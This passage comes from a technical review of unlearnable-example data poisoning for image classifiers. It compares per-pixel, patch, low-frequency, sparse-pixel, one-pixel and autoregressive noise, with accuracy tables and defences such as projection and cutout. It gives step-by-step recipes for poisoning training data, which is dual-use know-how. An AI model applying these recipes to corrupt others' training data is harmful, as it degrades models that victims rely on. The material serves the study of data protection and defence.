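| STL-10 | 500 | 83.65 | 72.07 |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 75.30 | 73.90 |

The noise worked on the two datasets with thousands of images per class and mostly failed on STL-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 500 per class. The failure on STL-10 is more surprising. Its larger images had a budget of 3.0, which gives the same typical change per pixel value as 1.0 on CIFAR-10, and by the calculation for linear classifiers, the pattern should stand out three times as clearly. But STL-10 has only 5,000 training images, so 100 epochs with batches of 128 amount to about 4,000 weight updates, compared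 with about 39,000 on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 has the same number of updates as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many patterns, so each pattern appears a tenth as often in training.

This suggests that a network switches to relying on the noise only after many repetitions, though a comparison of four datasets that differ in other ways cannot prove it. Huang and colleagues' training curves on CIFAR-10 also support this explanation. Class-wise random noise does most of its damage there after about epoch 15, so a victim who stops training around then can avoid most of that damage.

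A later experiment shows more directly that the network learns image content first. In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) saved a ResNet-18 after every epoch of training on CIFAR-10 with this kind of noise. They then retrained only the last layer of each saved network on 5,000 clean images. The best saved network reached 66.79% accuracy, compared with 35.97% for a network with random weights. The useful features appeared only in the first epochs, and further training on the noise corrupted them.

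Huang and colleagues link the success of class-wise random noise to neural networks' tendency to pick up high-frequency detail, meaning rapid changes from pixel to pixel. Per-pixel noise has most of its energy at these high frequencies. But if that tendency were strong enough to explain the attack, one would expect networks to rely on the noise sooner than they do.

### The amount of noise and the training settings

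In the autoregressive paper, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also halved the length of the noise from 1.0 to 0.5, which lowers the typical change per pixel value from 4.6/255 to 2.3/255. ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 18.45% to 93.76%, slightly above the 93.62% it reached on clean data, so the shorter noise had no measurable effect. They tested no length in between, so it is unclear whether the change is gradual or abrupt.

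Stronger noise helps the poisoner in some cases where noise of length 1.0 failed. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (2023) randomly set every pixel value of the pattern to either +8/255 or −8/255, which gives the pattern a length of 1.74. The clean accuracies in this table come from their study.

| Network and dataset | Clean data (%) | Length 1.0 (%) | Limit of ±8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.37 | 18.45 | 10.03 |
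| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 84.99 | 74.47 | 29.66 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 74.14 | 73.90 | 1.30 |

On CIFAR-100, the noise went from ineffective to lowering accuracy almost to 1%, the level of random guessing. The 500 images per class were evidently enough for the network to learn a stronger pattern. The larger noise budget is the most likely cause of the change, but the later study also trained for 60 epochs instead of 100 and lowered the learning rate gradually instead of in one step. The later study did not report the corresponding accuracies for VGG-19, EfficientNet or STL-10, so their resistance might also disappear with more noise.

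Training settings greatly affect the results at length 1.0. The autoregressive paper combined three optimisers (stochastic gradient descent with and without momentum, and Adam) with three schedules for lowering the learning rate. Over the nine combinations, ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 averaged 33.39%, with a spread of ±31.24. Individual results are not available, but a spread this wide means that accuracy was not usually near 33%. The noise may work under most settings and fail almost entirely under a few. For example, seven results of 18% and two of 88% would give a mean of 33.6% and a standard deviation of 30.9.

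The comparisons between networks and datasets are hard to trust in detail because the figures have no error bars and all come from a single optimiser and schedule. Length 1.0 also seems close to the point where the noise stops working, so another learning rate or another random draw of the patterns could change the result for VGG-19 or ResNet-18 considerably. Ranking the networks by resistance would require repeated runs at several lengths.

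Noise can poison a model without any spatial correlation. ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with class-wise per-pixel noise ended with low accuracy in Huang and colleagues' experiment and in both studies by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, across three distributions of pixel values and different training schedules. These results don't show whether correlation makes a poison more reliable or lets it work with less noise.

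### Recovering the pattern by averaging

In the autoregressive paper, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues concentrated on sample-wise noise because averaging a class's images exposes any shared pattern. If a victim averages $n$ images of class $y$, the result is

$$\bar{x}_y = v_y+\mu_y+r,$$

where $v_y$ is the pattern, $\mu_y$ is the average picture of the class, and $r$ is what remains of the individual images. In CIFAR-10, the value of a given pixel varies between images by about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaging 5,000 images shrinks this to about 0.9/255, well below the size of the pattern. With 100 images, perhaps one person's photographs, the remainder is still about 6/255 and could partly hide the noise.

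Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (2023) averaged the images of each class for two attacks, Yu and colleagues' patch noise and another that alters one pixel per image. The averages showed the patterns, but blurred and mixed with image content. Subtracting each class's average from its training images did not defeat either attack, and ResNet-18 still reached only 13.05% and 12.62% accuracy on clean test images.

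The formula suggests this is because subtracting the average removes $v_y$ but also subtracts $\mu_y$, which is different for every class. This replaces the poisoner's class-wise pattern with a new one, the negative of the average picture, which a network can learn instead. The victim cannot make the same correction to a test image without knowing its label.

Per-pixel noise should be easier to isolate than patches because the average picture of a class is smooth, while the noise changes at every pixel. A victim could blur the average and subtract only the difference between the sharp and blurred versions. This would remove most of the noise and little of $\mu_y$. The team did not try this variant.

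They did find another method that works well on shared per-pixel noise. They first train a linear classifier on the poisoned images, and its weights come to resemble the patterns. They then use orthogonal projection to remove the part of every image that lies along the ten directions those weights span, which takes away only ten of the image's 3,072 dimensions. With class-wise per-pixel noise on CIFAR-10, this raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 10.03% to 90.37%. The same treatment of clean data gave 90.16%, so the projection undid essentially all of the noise's damage.

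On CIFAR-100, the projection raised accuracy from 1.30% to only 51.23%, though this was still far better than the 26.78% it gave on clean images. A likely reason is that a linear classifier trained on clean images learns real features of the classes, which the projection then removes. When trained on poisoned images, the classifier relies on the noise, so the projection removes more noise and less content.

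## Uniform colour regions and low-frequency noise

Reshaped noise differed from patch noise both in having no blocks and in being shared much less among the images of a class. In *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues separated these differences by varying the block size in class-wise noise, where all images of a class share the whole pattern. ResNet-18's final accuracy was about equally low with large patches and with per-pixel noise, but it stayed low throughout training with patches and first rose to 67% with per-pixel noise.

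### Changing the patch size

To make noise with $n$ regions, the poisoner draws $n$ colours for each class, setting each colour's red, green and blue values to +8/255 or −8/255 by coin flip. Each colour fills one region of the 32×32 image. With 16 regions, the blocks measure 8×8 pixels, the size Yu and colleagues used. With 1,024 regions, every pixel has its own colour, so the noise is per-pixel. All values are at the limit, so every pattern has the same ℓ2 length, 1.74.

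The team trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs with each kind of noise. The neighbour correlations in the table (1 if adjacent pixels always match, 0 if they are unrelated) were derived from the recipe rather than taken from the paper. The region size for 128 regions was also inferred, since 128 is not a square number.

| Regions | Region size | Neighbour correlation | Peak accuracy (%) | Final accuracy (%) |
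|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32×32 | 1.00 | 75.83 | 74.79 |
| 2 | 16×32 | 0.98 | 34.96 | 31.14 |
| 4 | 16×16 | 0.97 | 24.51 | 11.45 |
| 16 | 8×8 | 0.90 | 24.54 | 20.32 |
| 64 | 4×4 | 0.77 | 33.21 | 13.00 |
| 128 | 2×4 | 0.65 | 44.26 | 12.22 |
| 1,024 | 1×1 | 0.00 | 66.58 | 11.64 |

Noise with four colour regions and noise with 1,024 differ by 0.2 points in final accuracy but by 42 points in peak accuracy. The peak matters because a victim who keeps the best version of the network gets a usable classifier from per-pixel noise but a poor one from patches. Judged by final accuracy alone, patches would seem to bring no benefit, and 16 regions would seem worse than per-pixel noise.

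Peak accuracy rises at every step from 16 regions to 1,024. Final accuracy follows no clear pattern. It is 20% with 16 regions but below 14% with four and with 64, and nothing in the recipe explains the difference. The paper gives one result for each kind of noise, without error bars, so the difference could be due to the random choice of colours.

By peak accuracy, noise with four or 16 regions also beat all 11 optimised kinds of noise in the study. The best of those was class-wise error-minimising noise, at 33.22%. The team acknowledges that the patches are slightly visible.

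Noise that is easier to separate linearly is generally less effective against early stopping. Zhu and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to CIFAR-10 images with such noise added. The classifiers labelled 97.15% of the training images correctly with four regions, 99.87% with 16, and 100% with either 64 regions or per-pixel noise.

#### Too few colours for ten classes

Noise with a single region barely works, although it has the highest possible spatial correlation. This is only weak evidence that spatial correlation doesn't make noise effective, because the noise has too few colours to distinguish all ten CIFAR-10 classes. Three coin flips determine each colour, so only $2^3=8$ colours are possible, and ten independent draws produce about six different ones on average. A network that used only the noise could then classify about 60% of the training images correctly, and never more than 80%,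 so it has to learn from the image content to fit the rest.

A uniform tint may also be hard to use because photographs vary in overall colour by much more than 8/255. A network cannot easily distinguish a picture that has been tinted slightly red from one that shows something red.

With two regions there are 64 possible patterns, and the chance that ten classes all get different patterns is just under half. The paper does not report whether they did. With four regions there are 4,096 possible patterns, and the chance is about 99%. The comparison between four regions and 1,024 is therefore the informative part of the experiment, though the number of random values per pattern still rises from 12 to 3,072 as the patches get smaller.

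### Learning speed and peak accuracy

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues attribute these peaks to how quickly a network learns the noise. For 25 kinds of noise, they compared peak accuracy on clean images with the first epoch at which the average training loss fell below 0.5. Networks that reached that loss sooner tended to have lower peak accuracy.

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label. Guessing among ten classes gives a loss of 2.3, and a loss of 0.5 corresponds to a typical probability of 61%. The team describes the threshold as arbitrary but reasonable, because networks reached it by epoch 10 for nearly 85% of noise types. They show the relationship in a scatter plot but give no correlation coefficient.

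Failed attacks may produce some of this correlation. If the noise is a poor shortcut, the network lowers its training loss by learning image content, much as it would on clean images, so the loss falls at the usual pace and peak accuracy is high. For example, one of the 25 attacks, which remapped the colours of each image, left peak accuracy at 87.09%.

The region results only partly fit the explanation. The team writes that networks generally learn region noise faster as the number of regions grows, with a "sweet spot" at four and 16 regions. Faster learning should lower peak accuracy, but peak accuracy rises steadily beyond 16 regions.

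Experiments that change the learning speed while keeping the noise the same are more persuasive. Zhu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 16-region noise at several initial learning rates. At 0.01 and 0.001, training accuracy soon reached 100%, and clean accuracy either did not rise or rose slightly and fell back. At 0.0001, clean accuracy peaked much higher than at 0.01. A lower learning rate also slows the learning of image content, so the test does not isolate the speed of learning the noise. But it does show that the same noise can protect the data well or badly depending on how the network is trained.

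The features inside the network also differ. In their 2023 study, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues repeated their last-layer retraining test on three more networks, using both patches and per-pixel noise. The table gives the best accuracy of any saved network alongside the accuracy of an untrained one.

| Network | Untrained (%) | Trained on 4 regions (%) | Trained on per-pixel noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
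| VGG-16 | 35.69 | 43.29 | 72.08 |
| GoogLeNet | 48.08 | 48.65 | 62.19 |
| ViT | 37.40 | 52.60 | 55.58 |

VGG-16 learned a lot about the images before it switched to the per-pixel noise, but it learned little when the noise came in patches. GoogLeNet learned almost nothing useful from the images with patches, but ViT learned nearly as much with patches as with per-pixel noise.

### Patches on other networks and datasets

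Zhu and colleagues compared peak clean accuracy on five networks. They trained each network with four initial learning rates, from 0.1 to 0.0001, and kept the highest clean accuracy reached at any point. This is a harder test for the poisoner than a single training run. WRN-34-10 is a deeper and wider relative of ResNet-18.

| Network, on CIFAR-10 | Per-pixel noise: highest (%) | 4 regions: highest (%) | 16 regions: highest (%) |
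|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 69.47 | 35.48 | 31.29 |
| ResNet-18 | 79.30 | 32.06 | 35.81 |
| WRN-34-10 | 81.84 | 34.09 | 39.64 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.78 | 34.15 | 44.67 |
| ViT | 58.10 | 30.13 | 31.00 |

Uniform colour regions reduced accuracy more than per-pixel noise on every network, by between 27 and 50 percentage points. The ranking was the same for ResNet-18 on two harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, the highest accuracy was 55.47% with per-pixel noise, 13.17% with four regions and 20.37% with 16. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the figures were 35.23%, 10.80% and 12.72%.

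In the autoregressive paper, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues ran the same broad tests on region noise as on per-pixel noise, at the same ℓ2 length of 1.0. This region noise was weaker than the noise in the patch-size experiment. They drew its red, green and blue values from a normal distribution instead of using coin flips, so the number of colours was no longer limited.

| Network, on CIFAR-10 | 4 regions (%) | 16 regions (%) | Per-pixel noise (%) |
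|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 20.75 | 15.75 | 18.45 |
| VGG-19 | 25.39 | 19.86 | 81.98 |
| GoogLeNet | 25.25 | 12.97 | 12.53 |
| MobileNet | 22.23 | 19.67 | 46.61 |
| EfficientNet | 18.64 | 16.94 | 86.89 |
| DenseNet | 24.21 | 24.16 | 9.96 |
| ViT | 35.18 | 25.49 | 74.47 |

On ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet, patches (16 regions) and per-pixel noise gave accuracies within three points of each other, and on DenseNet per-pixel noise was clearly stronger. On the networks where per-pixel noise failed, accuracy was lower with patches than with per-pixel noise, by 62 points on VGG-19, 70 on EfficientNet and 49 on ViT. No network exceeded 26% accuracy with patches, so a poisoner who does not know the victim's network has a strong reason to choose them even if the victim never stops training early.

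ResNet-18 gave a similar result across datasets. On SVHN, where per-pixel noise already worked, accuracy was 9.80% with four regions and 6.39% with 16. On CIFAR-100, where per-pixel noise of this length had almost no effect, patches reduced accuracy to 9.14% with four regions and 2.99% with 16, so 500 training images per class were enough for the network to learn them. Patches were less effective on STL-10, where accuracy was 41.36% with four regions and 31.21% with 16, but they were still far more effective than per-pixel noise, which left accuracy at 72.07%.

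The two studies disagree on how many regions work best. In the autoregressive paper, 16 regions did at least as well as four on all seven networks and all four datasets, while in Zhu and colleagues' tests, four regions usually gave lower peak accuracy. Four regions may be less effective because each pattern consists of only 12 numbers, compared with 48 for 16 regions, so with 100 classes some patterns will be very similar. That would fit the threefold difference on CIFAR-100 in the autoregressive paper, but not Zhu and colleagues' peak results on the same dataset. The studies also differ in noise strength and the kind of accuracy they report, so it remains unclear which number of regions is better.

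### What a trained network recognises

Zhu and colleagues also tested what a network has learned by the end of training. They trained ResNet-18 on each kind of noise, then showed it the noise with no photograph behind it. In another test, they added the noise to a photograph from a different class and counted how often the network predicted the noise's class and how often the photograph's. They also covered the noise with random interference four times as strong.

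| Test images | Correct answer | Per-pixel noise (%) | 4 regions (%) | 16 regions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photograph | Photograph's class | 10.46 | 17.21 | 15.27 |
| Noise alone | Noise's class | 100.00 | 100.00 | 99.99 |
| Noise on a photograph of another class | Noise's class | 100.00 | 99.87 | 99.94 |
| Noise on a photograph of another class | Photograph's class | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
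| Noise with interference of +32/255 or −32/255 | Noise's class | 17.96 | 75.58 | 78.78 |
| Noise with interference spread evenly over ±32/255 | Noise's class | 32.17 | 97.74 | 98.25 |

In the middle rows there is almost no difference between patches and pixels. By the end of training, each network relies almost entirely on the noise rather than the photograph. This agrees with the similar final accuracies on ResNet-18, and it means that the higher peak with per-pixel noise came from an earlier stage of training that these predictions do not reflect.

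In the harsher interference test, the network trained on per-pixel noise was barely better than chance, while the two trained on patches were right more than three quarters of the time. The interference is unlikely to be a uniform change in brightness, although the formula in the paper could also describe one. The same networks scored 100% after a uniform shift of 0.5, which is four times as large as 32/255.

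The per-pixel pattern was still detectable. A linear classifier that compared every value with the original pattern would obtain a signal about $\sqrt{3072}\times 8/32\approx 14$ times as large as the typical interference, but ResNet-18 evidently did not combine the values this way. A much simpler operation is enough for patches. Averaging one colour channel over an 8×8 block reduces the interference from 32/255 to 4/255 and leaves the block's value of 8/255 intact. With per-pixel noise, averaging neighbouring pixels cancels the pattern along with the interference.

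### Low-frequency noise

If patches work because neighbouring pixels have similar values, smoother noise might work even better. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also tested this, because earlier research had found that neural networks favour low-frequency patterns, which change slowly across an image.

They built the noise with the discrete cosine transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. For each class and colour channel, the poisoner draws an $n\times n$ block of normal random numbers $g_{uv}$ and uses them as the strengths of the slowest waves. All faster waves get a strength of zero. The inverse transform then turns the numbers into an image. With the usual normalisation, the value at row $r$ and column $s$, both counted from 0, is

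$$\delta_{rs}=\sum_{u=0}^{n-1}\sum_{v=0}^{n-1} a_u a_v\, g_{uv}\cos\frac{\pi(2r+1)u}{64}\cos\frac{\pi(2s+1)v}{64},$$

where $a_0=\sqrt{1/32}$ and every other $a_u$ is $1/4$. The term with $u=v=0$ is a uniform tint. A wave with $u=1$ goes from light to dark once between the top and the bottom of the image, and one with $u=7$ changes direction seven times as often. A 2×2 block therefore gives a soft colour gradient, while an 8×8 block gives a pattern of blurred spots.

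An $n\times n$ block uses as many random numbers as noise with $n^2$ regions, counting the three colour channels. The last column of the table gives the peak for the matching region noise if the study tested it. The correlations are again calculated from the recipe.

| Block | Neighbour correlation | Peak accuracy (%) | Final accuracy (%) | Peak with $n^2$ regions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 0.98 | 53.51 | 45.36 | 24.51 |
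| 3×3 | 0.97 | 43.36 | 42.71 | – |
| 4×4 | 0.96 | 48.59 | 48.59 | 24.54 |
| 5×5 | 0.95 | 47.16 | 29.12 | – |
| 6×6 | 0.93 | 51.04 | 39.40 | – |
| 7×7 | 0.91 | 53.72 | 32.74 | – |
| 8×8 | 0.89 | 75.96 | 41.54 | 33.21 |

Neighbour correlation alone does not determine how well these recipes work. Low-frequency noise did worse than region noise in all three matched pairs, by 24 to 43 points at the peak, although its neighbour correlation was higher each time. The 8×8 block has about the same neighbour correlation as 16 regions (0.89 and 0.90) but three times the peak accuracy.

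However, the comparison may be unfair to the smooth noise, because region noise uses the full ±8/255 at every pixel, while a smooth wave reaches its maximum in only a few places. The paper states that the noise stays within ±8/255 but does not explain how the team fitted the waves into that limit, and the method makes a large difference.

If they scaled each pattern until its largest value was 8/255, the noise would have an ℓ2 length of only 0.5 to 0.6 and about a tenth of the energy of region noise, because the largest value in patterns like these is typically three to three and a half times the root mean square. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues reduced region noise to a length of 0.5 in the autoregressive paper, ResNet-18's accuracy rose to 57.48% with four regions and 47.35% with 16. The final accuracies with low-frequency noise made from the same number of random values were 45.36%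 and 48.59%. Smooth waves and hard-edged patches may therefore be about equally effective at roughly equal length, and the apparent weakness of low-frequency noise could be due entirely to its lower strength.

Alternatively, the team may have clipped the values at ±8/255 without scaling them first. The waves in the formula are strong enough that most values would then sit at the limit, giving an ℓ2 length of about 1.5 or more. The smooth noise would then have had nearly as much energy as the patches, and its failure would be evidence that only some forms of correlation help. The study didn't test both kinds of noise at the same ℓ2 length, which would resolve the question.

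Later work has moved away from choosing a single frequency band, and *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) presents a method whose effect does not depend on one. In tests with ResNet-18, stronger versions of the noise remained effective after a low-pass filter had removed the fine detail from the images, but they were also easier to see.

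## Patterns made of a few altered pixels

Noise can also poison a model by changing a few pixels drastically and leaving the rest of the image unchanged. Such noise has almost no spatial correlation, because the neighbours of an altered pixel usually keep their original values. Two studies found that models trained on images with this noise have low accuracy on clean images, and in one of them the noise remained effective under augmentation that made a pattern of squares ineffective. Spatial correlation therefore seems to matter mainly when each pixel can be changed only slightly.

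Noise that alters only a few pixels can still be large. Turning a single pixel from black to white changes each of its three colour values from 0 to 1, which gives an ℓ2 length of $\sqrt3\approx1.73$. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives almost the same length, 1.74.

### Random bright pixels

Evtimov, Covert and colleagues (2021), in *Disrupting Model Training with Adversarial Shortcuts*, proposed three ways to mark the training images of each class. The sparsest sets a few randomly chosen colour values to their maximum. For each class $k$, the poisoner draws a normal random number with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation 0.2 for every value in the image. The mask $\Delta_k$ is 1 where that number exceeds 0.5 and 0 everywhere else. An image $x_i$ of the class then becomes

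$$x_i'=(1-\Delta_k)\odot x_i+\Delta_k\,x_{\max},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $x_{\max}$ is the highest possible pixel value. All images of the class get the same values at the same places, whatever was there before.

With $\mu=0.01$, a number must be at least 2.45 standard deviations above the mean to exceed 0.5, which happens about 0.7% of the time. On CIFAR-10 this selects 22 of the 3,072 values on average. The mask treats the three colour channels separately, so an altered pixel usually has only one channel at its maximum, and a dark grey pixel might turn bright red. Values in CIFAR-10 average about 0.47 with a standard deviation of about 0.25, so raising 22 of them to 1 gives a perturbation with a typical length of about 2.7. Its squared length is around two and a half times that of noise at the full ±8/255.

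Evtimov and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs with four learning rates and four random seeds, then reported the best accuracy of any run, which favours the victim. The sparse mask still held accuracy to at most 40%, compared with over 70% for clean data. That clean accuracy is far below the 94% that ResNet-18 usually reaches, which makes the drop hard to compare with other studies. The team attributes the low clean accuracy to limited computing power or too little tuning.

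In the same setup, networks reached up to 60% accuracy on data protected by an optimised attack that Fowl and colleagues developed before their error-maximising noise. That attack was limited to changes of ±8/255, so it could not add as much noise as the sparse mask typically did.

The mask also worked on the full ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. A ResNet-18 trained on the protected images fitted up to 90% of them, but its accuracy on clean images stayed below 30%, compared with over 50% after clean training. The team tested only one group of settings there because of limited resources. With the same $\mu$, the mask alters about 1,070 of the 150,528 values in a 224×224-pixel image.

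### Digits and brightness squares

Another of the three methods writes the class number across each image in handwritten digits. In CIFAR-10, for example, airplanes are class 0, so every airplane image gets a handwritten zero, picked at random from a collection and blended in at half strength. Accuracy stayed below 40% on CIFAR-10 and below 30% on ImageNet. The digits vary from image to image but are easy to see.

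The remaining method changes the brightness of overlapping squares, 32 of them per class on CIFAR-10 and 600 on ImageNet. The poisoner places each square at random and decides by coin flip whether to darken or brighten it. Darkening multiplies the pixels by a number $\gamma$, and brightening multiplies them by $2-\gamma$. The product of all these factors is a class mask $B_k$, and the altered image is

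$$x_i'=B_k\odot x_i.$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, one darkening square reduces the brightness of its pixels by 10%. Where a brightening square overlaps it, the two almost cancel, since the combined factor is $0.9\times1.1=0.99$. This setting also kept the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 below 40%.

For aggressive augmentation, the team cropped the training images to 28×28 pixels, flipped them, shifted them by up to a tenth of their width, rotated them by up to 30 degrees, and randomly changed their brightness and contrast. The networks could then learn effectively again from images with the squares, but the best accuracy with sparse pixels did not improve. The team suggests $\gamma=0.70$ for the squares instead, which makes them more visible.

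This result is evidence against a general rule that blocks resist augmentation better than isolated pixels, a rule that the failure of Yu and colleagues' reshaped noise might suggest. It does not show that isolated pixels are better at equal strength, because the two patterns differ in several ways:

- **Size of each change.** A mid-grey value of 0.5 changes by about 13/255 inside one square. The sparse mask raises the same value by about 128/255.
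- **Dependence on the image.** A square changes bright pixels more than dark ones and leaves black pixels as they were. The shared pattern is therefore faint in dark pictures, whereas the sparse mask produces the same maximum values in every picture.
- **Resemblance to ordinary content.** Photographs are full of areas that are slightly lighter or darker than their surroundings, and the augmentation itself varies the brightness. Isolated dots at full intensity are much rarer.

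The total amount of noise may have been similar. If the squares changed every value by 10%, the ℓ2 length of the noise would be about 2.9 on CIFAR-10, close to the 2.7 of the sparse mask. The paper does not give the size of the squares, however. A fairer test would add blocks of fixed colour, like those in patch noise, and use the same augmentation and ℓ2 length for both patterns.

### One pixel for each class

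*One-Pixel Shortcut* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reduced the pattern to a single pixel. Every image of a class gets the same colour at the same position. The poisoner chooses both by searching the images of the class, without a surrogate network.

The search considers only colours whose red, green and blue values are each 0 or 1. There are eight of these, including black and white, and a CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 positions, so each class has 8,192 candidates. For a position $p$ and a colour $\xi$, the difference from an image $x$ is

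$$D(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{3}\big|x_j(p)-\xi_j\big|,$$

where $j$ runs over the colour channels. The poisoner computes $D$ for all images of the class and picks the candidate with the highest value of

$$\frac{\text{mean of }D}{\text{variance of }D}.$$

A high mean implies that the new colour is unusual at that position, and a low variance implies that it is about equally unusual in every image. Suppose one candidate has a mean difference of 1.8 and a variance of 0.1, while another has a mean difference of 2.2 and a variance of 0.4. Their scores are 18 and 5.5, so the search selects the first candidate, whose difference is smaller but more consistent.

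Generating the poison took about 30 seconds, compared with about half an hour for error-minimising noise. Wu and colleagues then trained six networks on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, including the compact vision transformers CVT and CCT.

| Network | One pixel (%) | Error-minimising noise (%) | Clean data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 11.45 | 23.72 | 94.10 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 12.76 | 23.96 | 96.08 |
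| ResNet-18 | 15.56 | 19.58 | 94.01 |
| CCT-7-3×1 | 17.95 | 27.06 | 88.98 |
| CVT-7-4 | 18.21 | 27.60 | 87.46 |
| LeNet-5 | 22.19 | 26.98 | 70.27 |

The single pixel lowered accuracy more than error-minimising noise did on every network, although the two perturbations had different kinds of budget. Across six WideResNets with between 0.37 million and 146 million weights, accuracy ranged from 14.74% to 21.75% and showed no trend with size. On the first 100 classes of ImageNet, where the altered pixel is one of 50,176, ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 76.18% to 9.68%.

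Qin, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *APBench*, a benchmark of attacks and defences, obtained a similar 14.69% with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

#### Choosing the pixel at random

One-Pixel Shortcut needs no network, but it searches for the position and colour to use for each class, and this search makes a large difference. When Wu and colleagues picked both at random instead, ResNet-18's accuracy averaged 50.67% over ten runs, with a spread of ±11.29. Random choice may fail because some colours are already common at the chosen position, which leaves the mark faint or absent in many images. The search avoids such colours and needs few images. Using only 1% of the training set, it found pixels that reduced accuracy to 32.87%.

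The team also tested position and colour separately. ResNet-18 reached 46.22% accuracy when each class kept its chosen position but the colours were random, and 85.34% when each class kept a fixed colour but the position varied from image to image. A consistent position contributes more than a consistent colour, but the attack needs both to work well.

#### Cropping and flipping

These accuracies were measured with random cropping and flipping during training, which Wu and colleagues used by default and Qin and colleagues used in their standard training. The results are surprising at first because a mark's position matters, and cropping and flipping can move a mark that starts well inside the image to as many as 162 of the 1,024 positions.

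But a shifted pixel keeps its colour and its contrast with its neighbours, so the same convolutional filter can detect it in its new place. The pixel's approximate position is enough to help the network tell the classes apart. Reshaped noise has no comparably strong feature.

Cropping can also remove the mark entirely. It never removes a pixel that is at least four pixels from every edge, but it removes a corner pixel in 56 of the 81 possible crops. A randomly placed pixel is removed about 13% of the time. When the mark is removed, the network can fit the image's label only from its content. This may be another reason for the weak results with random pixels, though the search does not take cropping into account either.

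### Why an isolated pixel can be enough

A 3×3 filter receives 27 colour values at a time. Within that window, per-pixel noise at the full ±8/255 has an L2 norm of only 0.16, although its norm over a whole CIFAR-10 image is 1.74. Changing a single pixel can produce a norm of up to 1.73 in the same window, more than ten times that of the per-pixel noise there. The network has to combine evidence from many places to recognise the weaker noise. Averaging neighbouring values is enough to reveal a patch, and a sufficiently bright or dark pixel stands out even without averaging.

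Networks also learn less about the images before they start relying on a strong isolated pixel than they do with weak per-pixel noise. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (2023) applied their last-layer retraining test to both, using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The best saved network reached 47.70% accuracy with the single pixel, 48.09% with four colour regions and 66.79% with per-pixel noise. The single pixel and the colour regions gave similar results despite their opposite spatial arrangements, so a lack of correlation between neighbouring pixels cannot by itself explain why networks learn more from images with per-pixel noise.

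Wu and colleagues tested what the final network relied on by adding the perturbations to other images. The network predicted the class of the perturbation 72.43% of the time, compared with 48.97% for a network trained and tested on error-minimising noise. The test may understate how much the network relied on the single pixel. Each perturbation is the difference between the chosen colour and one image's original colour, so adding it to another image does not reproduce the chosen colour exactly.

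### Visibility and removal

The large changes that make these patterns effective also make them easier to find. In a 32×32 image, a close look can reveal a pixel that clashes with those around it, although Wu and colleagues describe their altered images as virtually the same as the originals. A single pixel is easy to miss in a large photograph. Altering three pixels per class instead of one reduced ResNet-18's accuracy from 15.56% to 9.74% but made the change more visible.

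A victim can erase an isolated pixel without damaging much of the picture. Cutout, an augmentation that blanks out a random square during training, sometimes covers the altered pixel, and the network must then learn from the rest of the image. It raised accuracy to 61.68% in Wu and colleagues' tests and to 52.98% in Qin and colleagues' tests. The projection method that removes shared per-pixel noise worked better, raising accuracy from 15.35% to 87.94% in Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' tests.

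## Locally predictable noise and class-specific blur

In autoregressive noise, each pixel value is a fixed linear combination of values above it and to its left, so neighbouring values can be very different and still be perfectly predictable from one another. The noise has no blocks, bright dots or pattern common to a class, yet in most tests it poisons networks at least as well as patches do. Class-specific blur creates a similar local regularity by mixing each pixel with its neighbours in proportions that differ between classes.

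### Generating autoregressive noise

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues use a 3×3 window in which the first eight pixels, read row by row, determine the ninth. If $x_t$ is the value in the bottom-right corner and $x_{t-1}$ to $x_{t-8}$ are the values before it, counting backwards, the rule is

$$x_t=\beta_1x_{t-1}+\beta_2x_{t-2}+\dots+\beta_8x_{t-8}.$$

This is an autoregressive process, which normally includes a random term at each step. Here that term is zero, so only the starting values are random. Each class has its own coefficients $\beta$ for each of the three colour channels, which makes 30 processes for ten classes.

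For a CIFAR-10 image, the recipe works like this:

1. Take an empty 36×36 grid for each colour channel and fill the first two rows and the first two columns with random numbers from a normal distribution.
2. Place the window in the top-left corner and calculate its bottom-right value from the other eight.
3. Slide the window one pixel at a time, from left to right and then from top to bottom, until the grid is full.
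4. Cut off the first four rows and columns, which leaves 32×32 values. This removes the starting values and two more rows and columns, which the team found made the noise more effective.
5. Scale the three channels together to an ℓ2 length of 1.0 and add them to the image.

Every image gets new starting values, 140 per channel and 420 in total. The noise is therefore sample-wise, and images of the same class share only the coefficients.

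A 2×2 window makes the rule easy to check by hand. Suppose each new value is the value diagonally above and to the left, plus half the value above, minus half the value to the left. Starting from the top row and the left column, this rule produces the other four numbers:

```
 2  −4   6
 4  −2   0
−2   4  −4
```

The −2 in the centre, for example, is 2 + ½(−4) − ½(4). The spatial correlation of this grid, measured as before, is −0.43, compared with 0.38 for the 4×4 example of patch noise. Neighbouring values tend to have opposite signs, but the rule still determines each new value exactly.

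### A filter that cancels the noise

For every process there is a filter that gives zero everywhere on that process's noise. It consists of the eight coefficients followed by −1:

$$f=\begin{bmatrix}\beta_8&\beta_7&\beta_6\\ \beta_5&\beta_4&\beta_3\\ \beta_2&\beta_1&-1\end{bmatrix}$$

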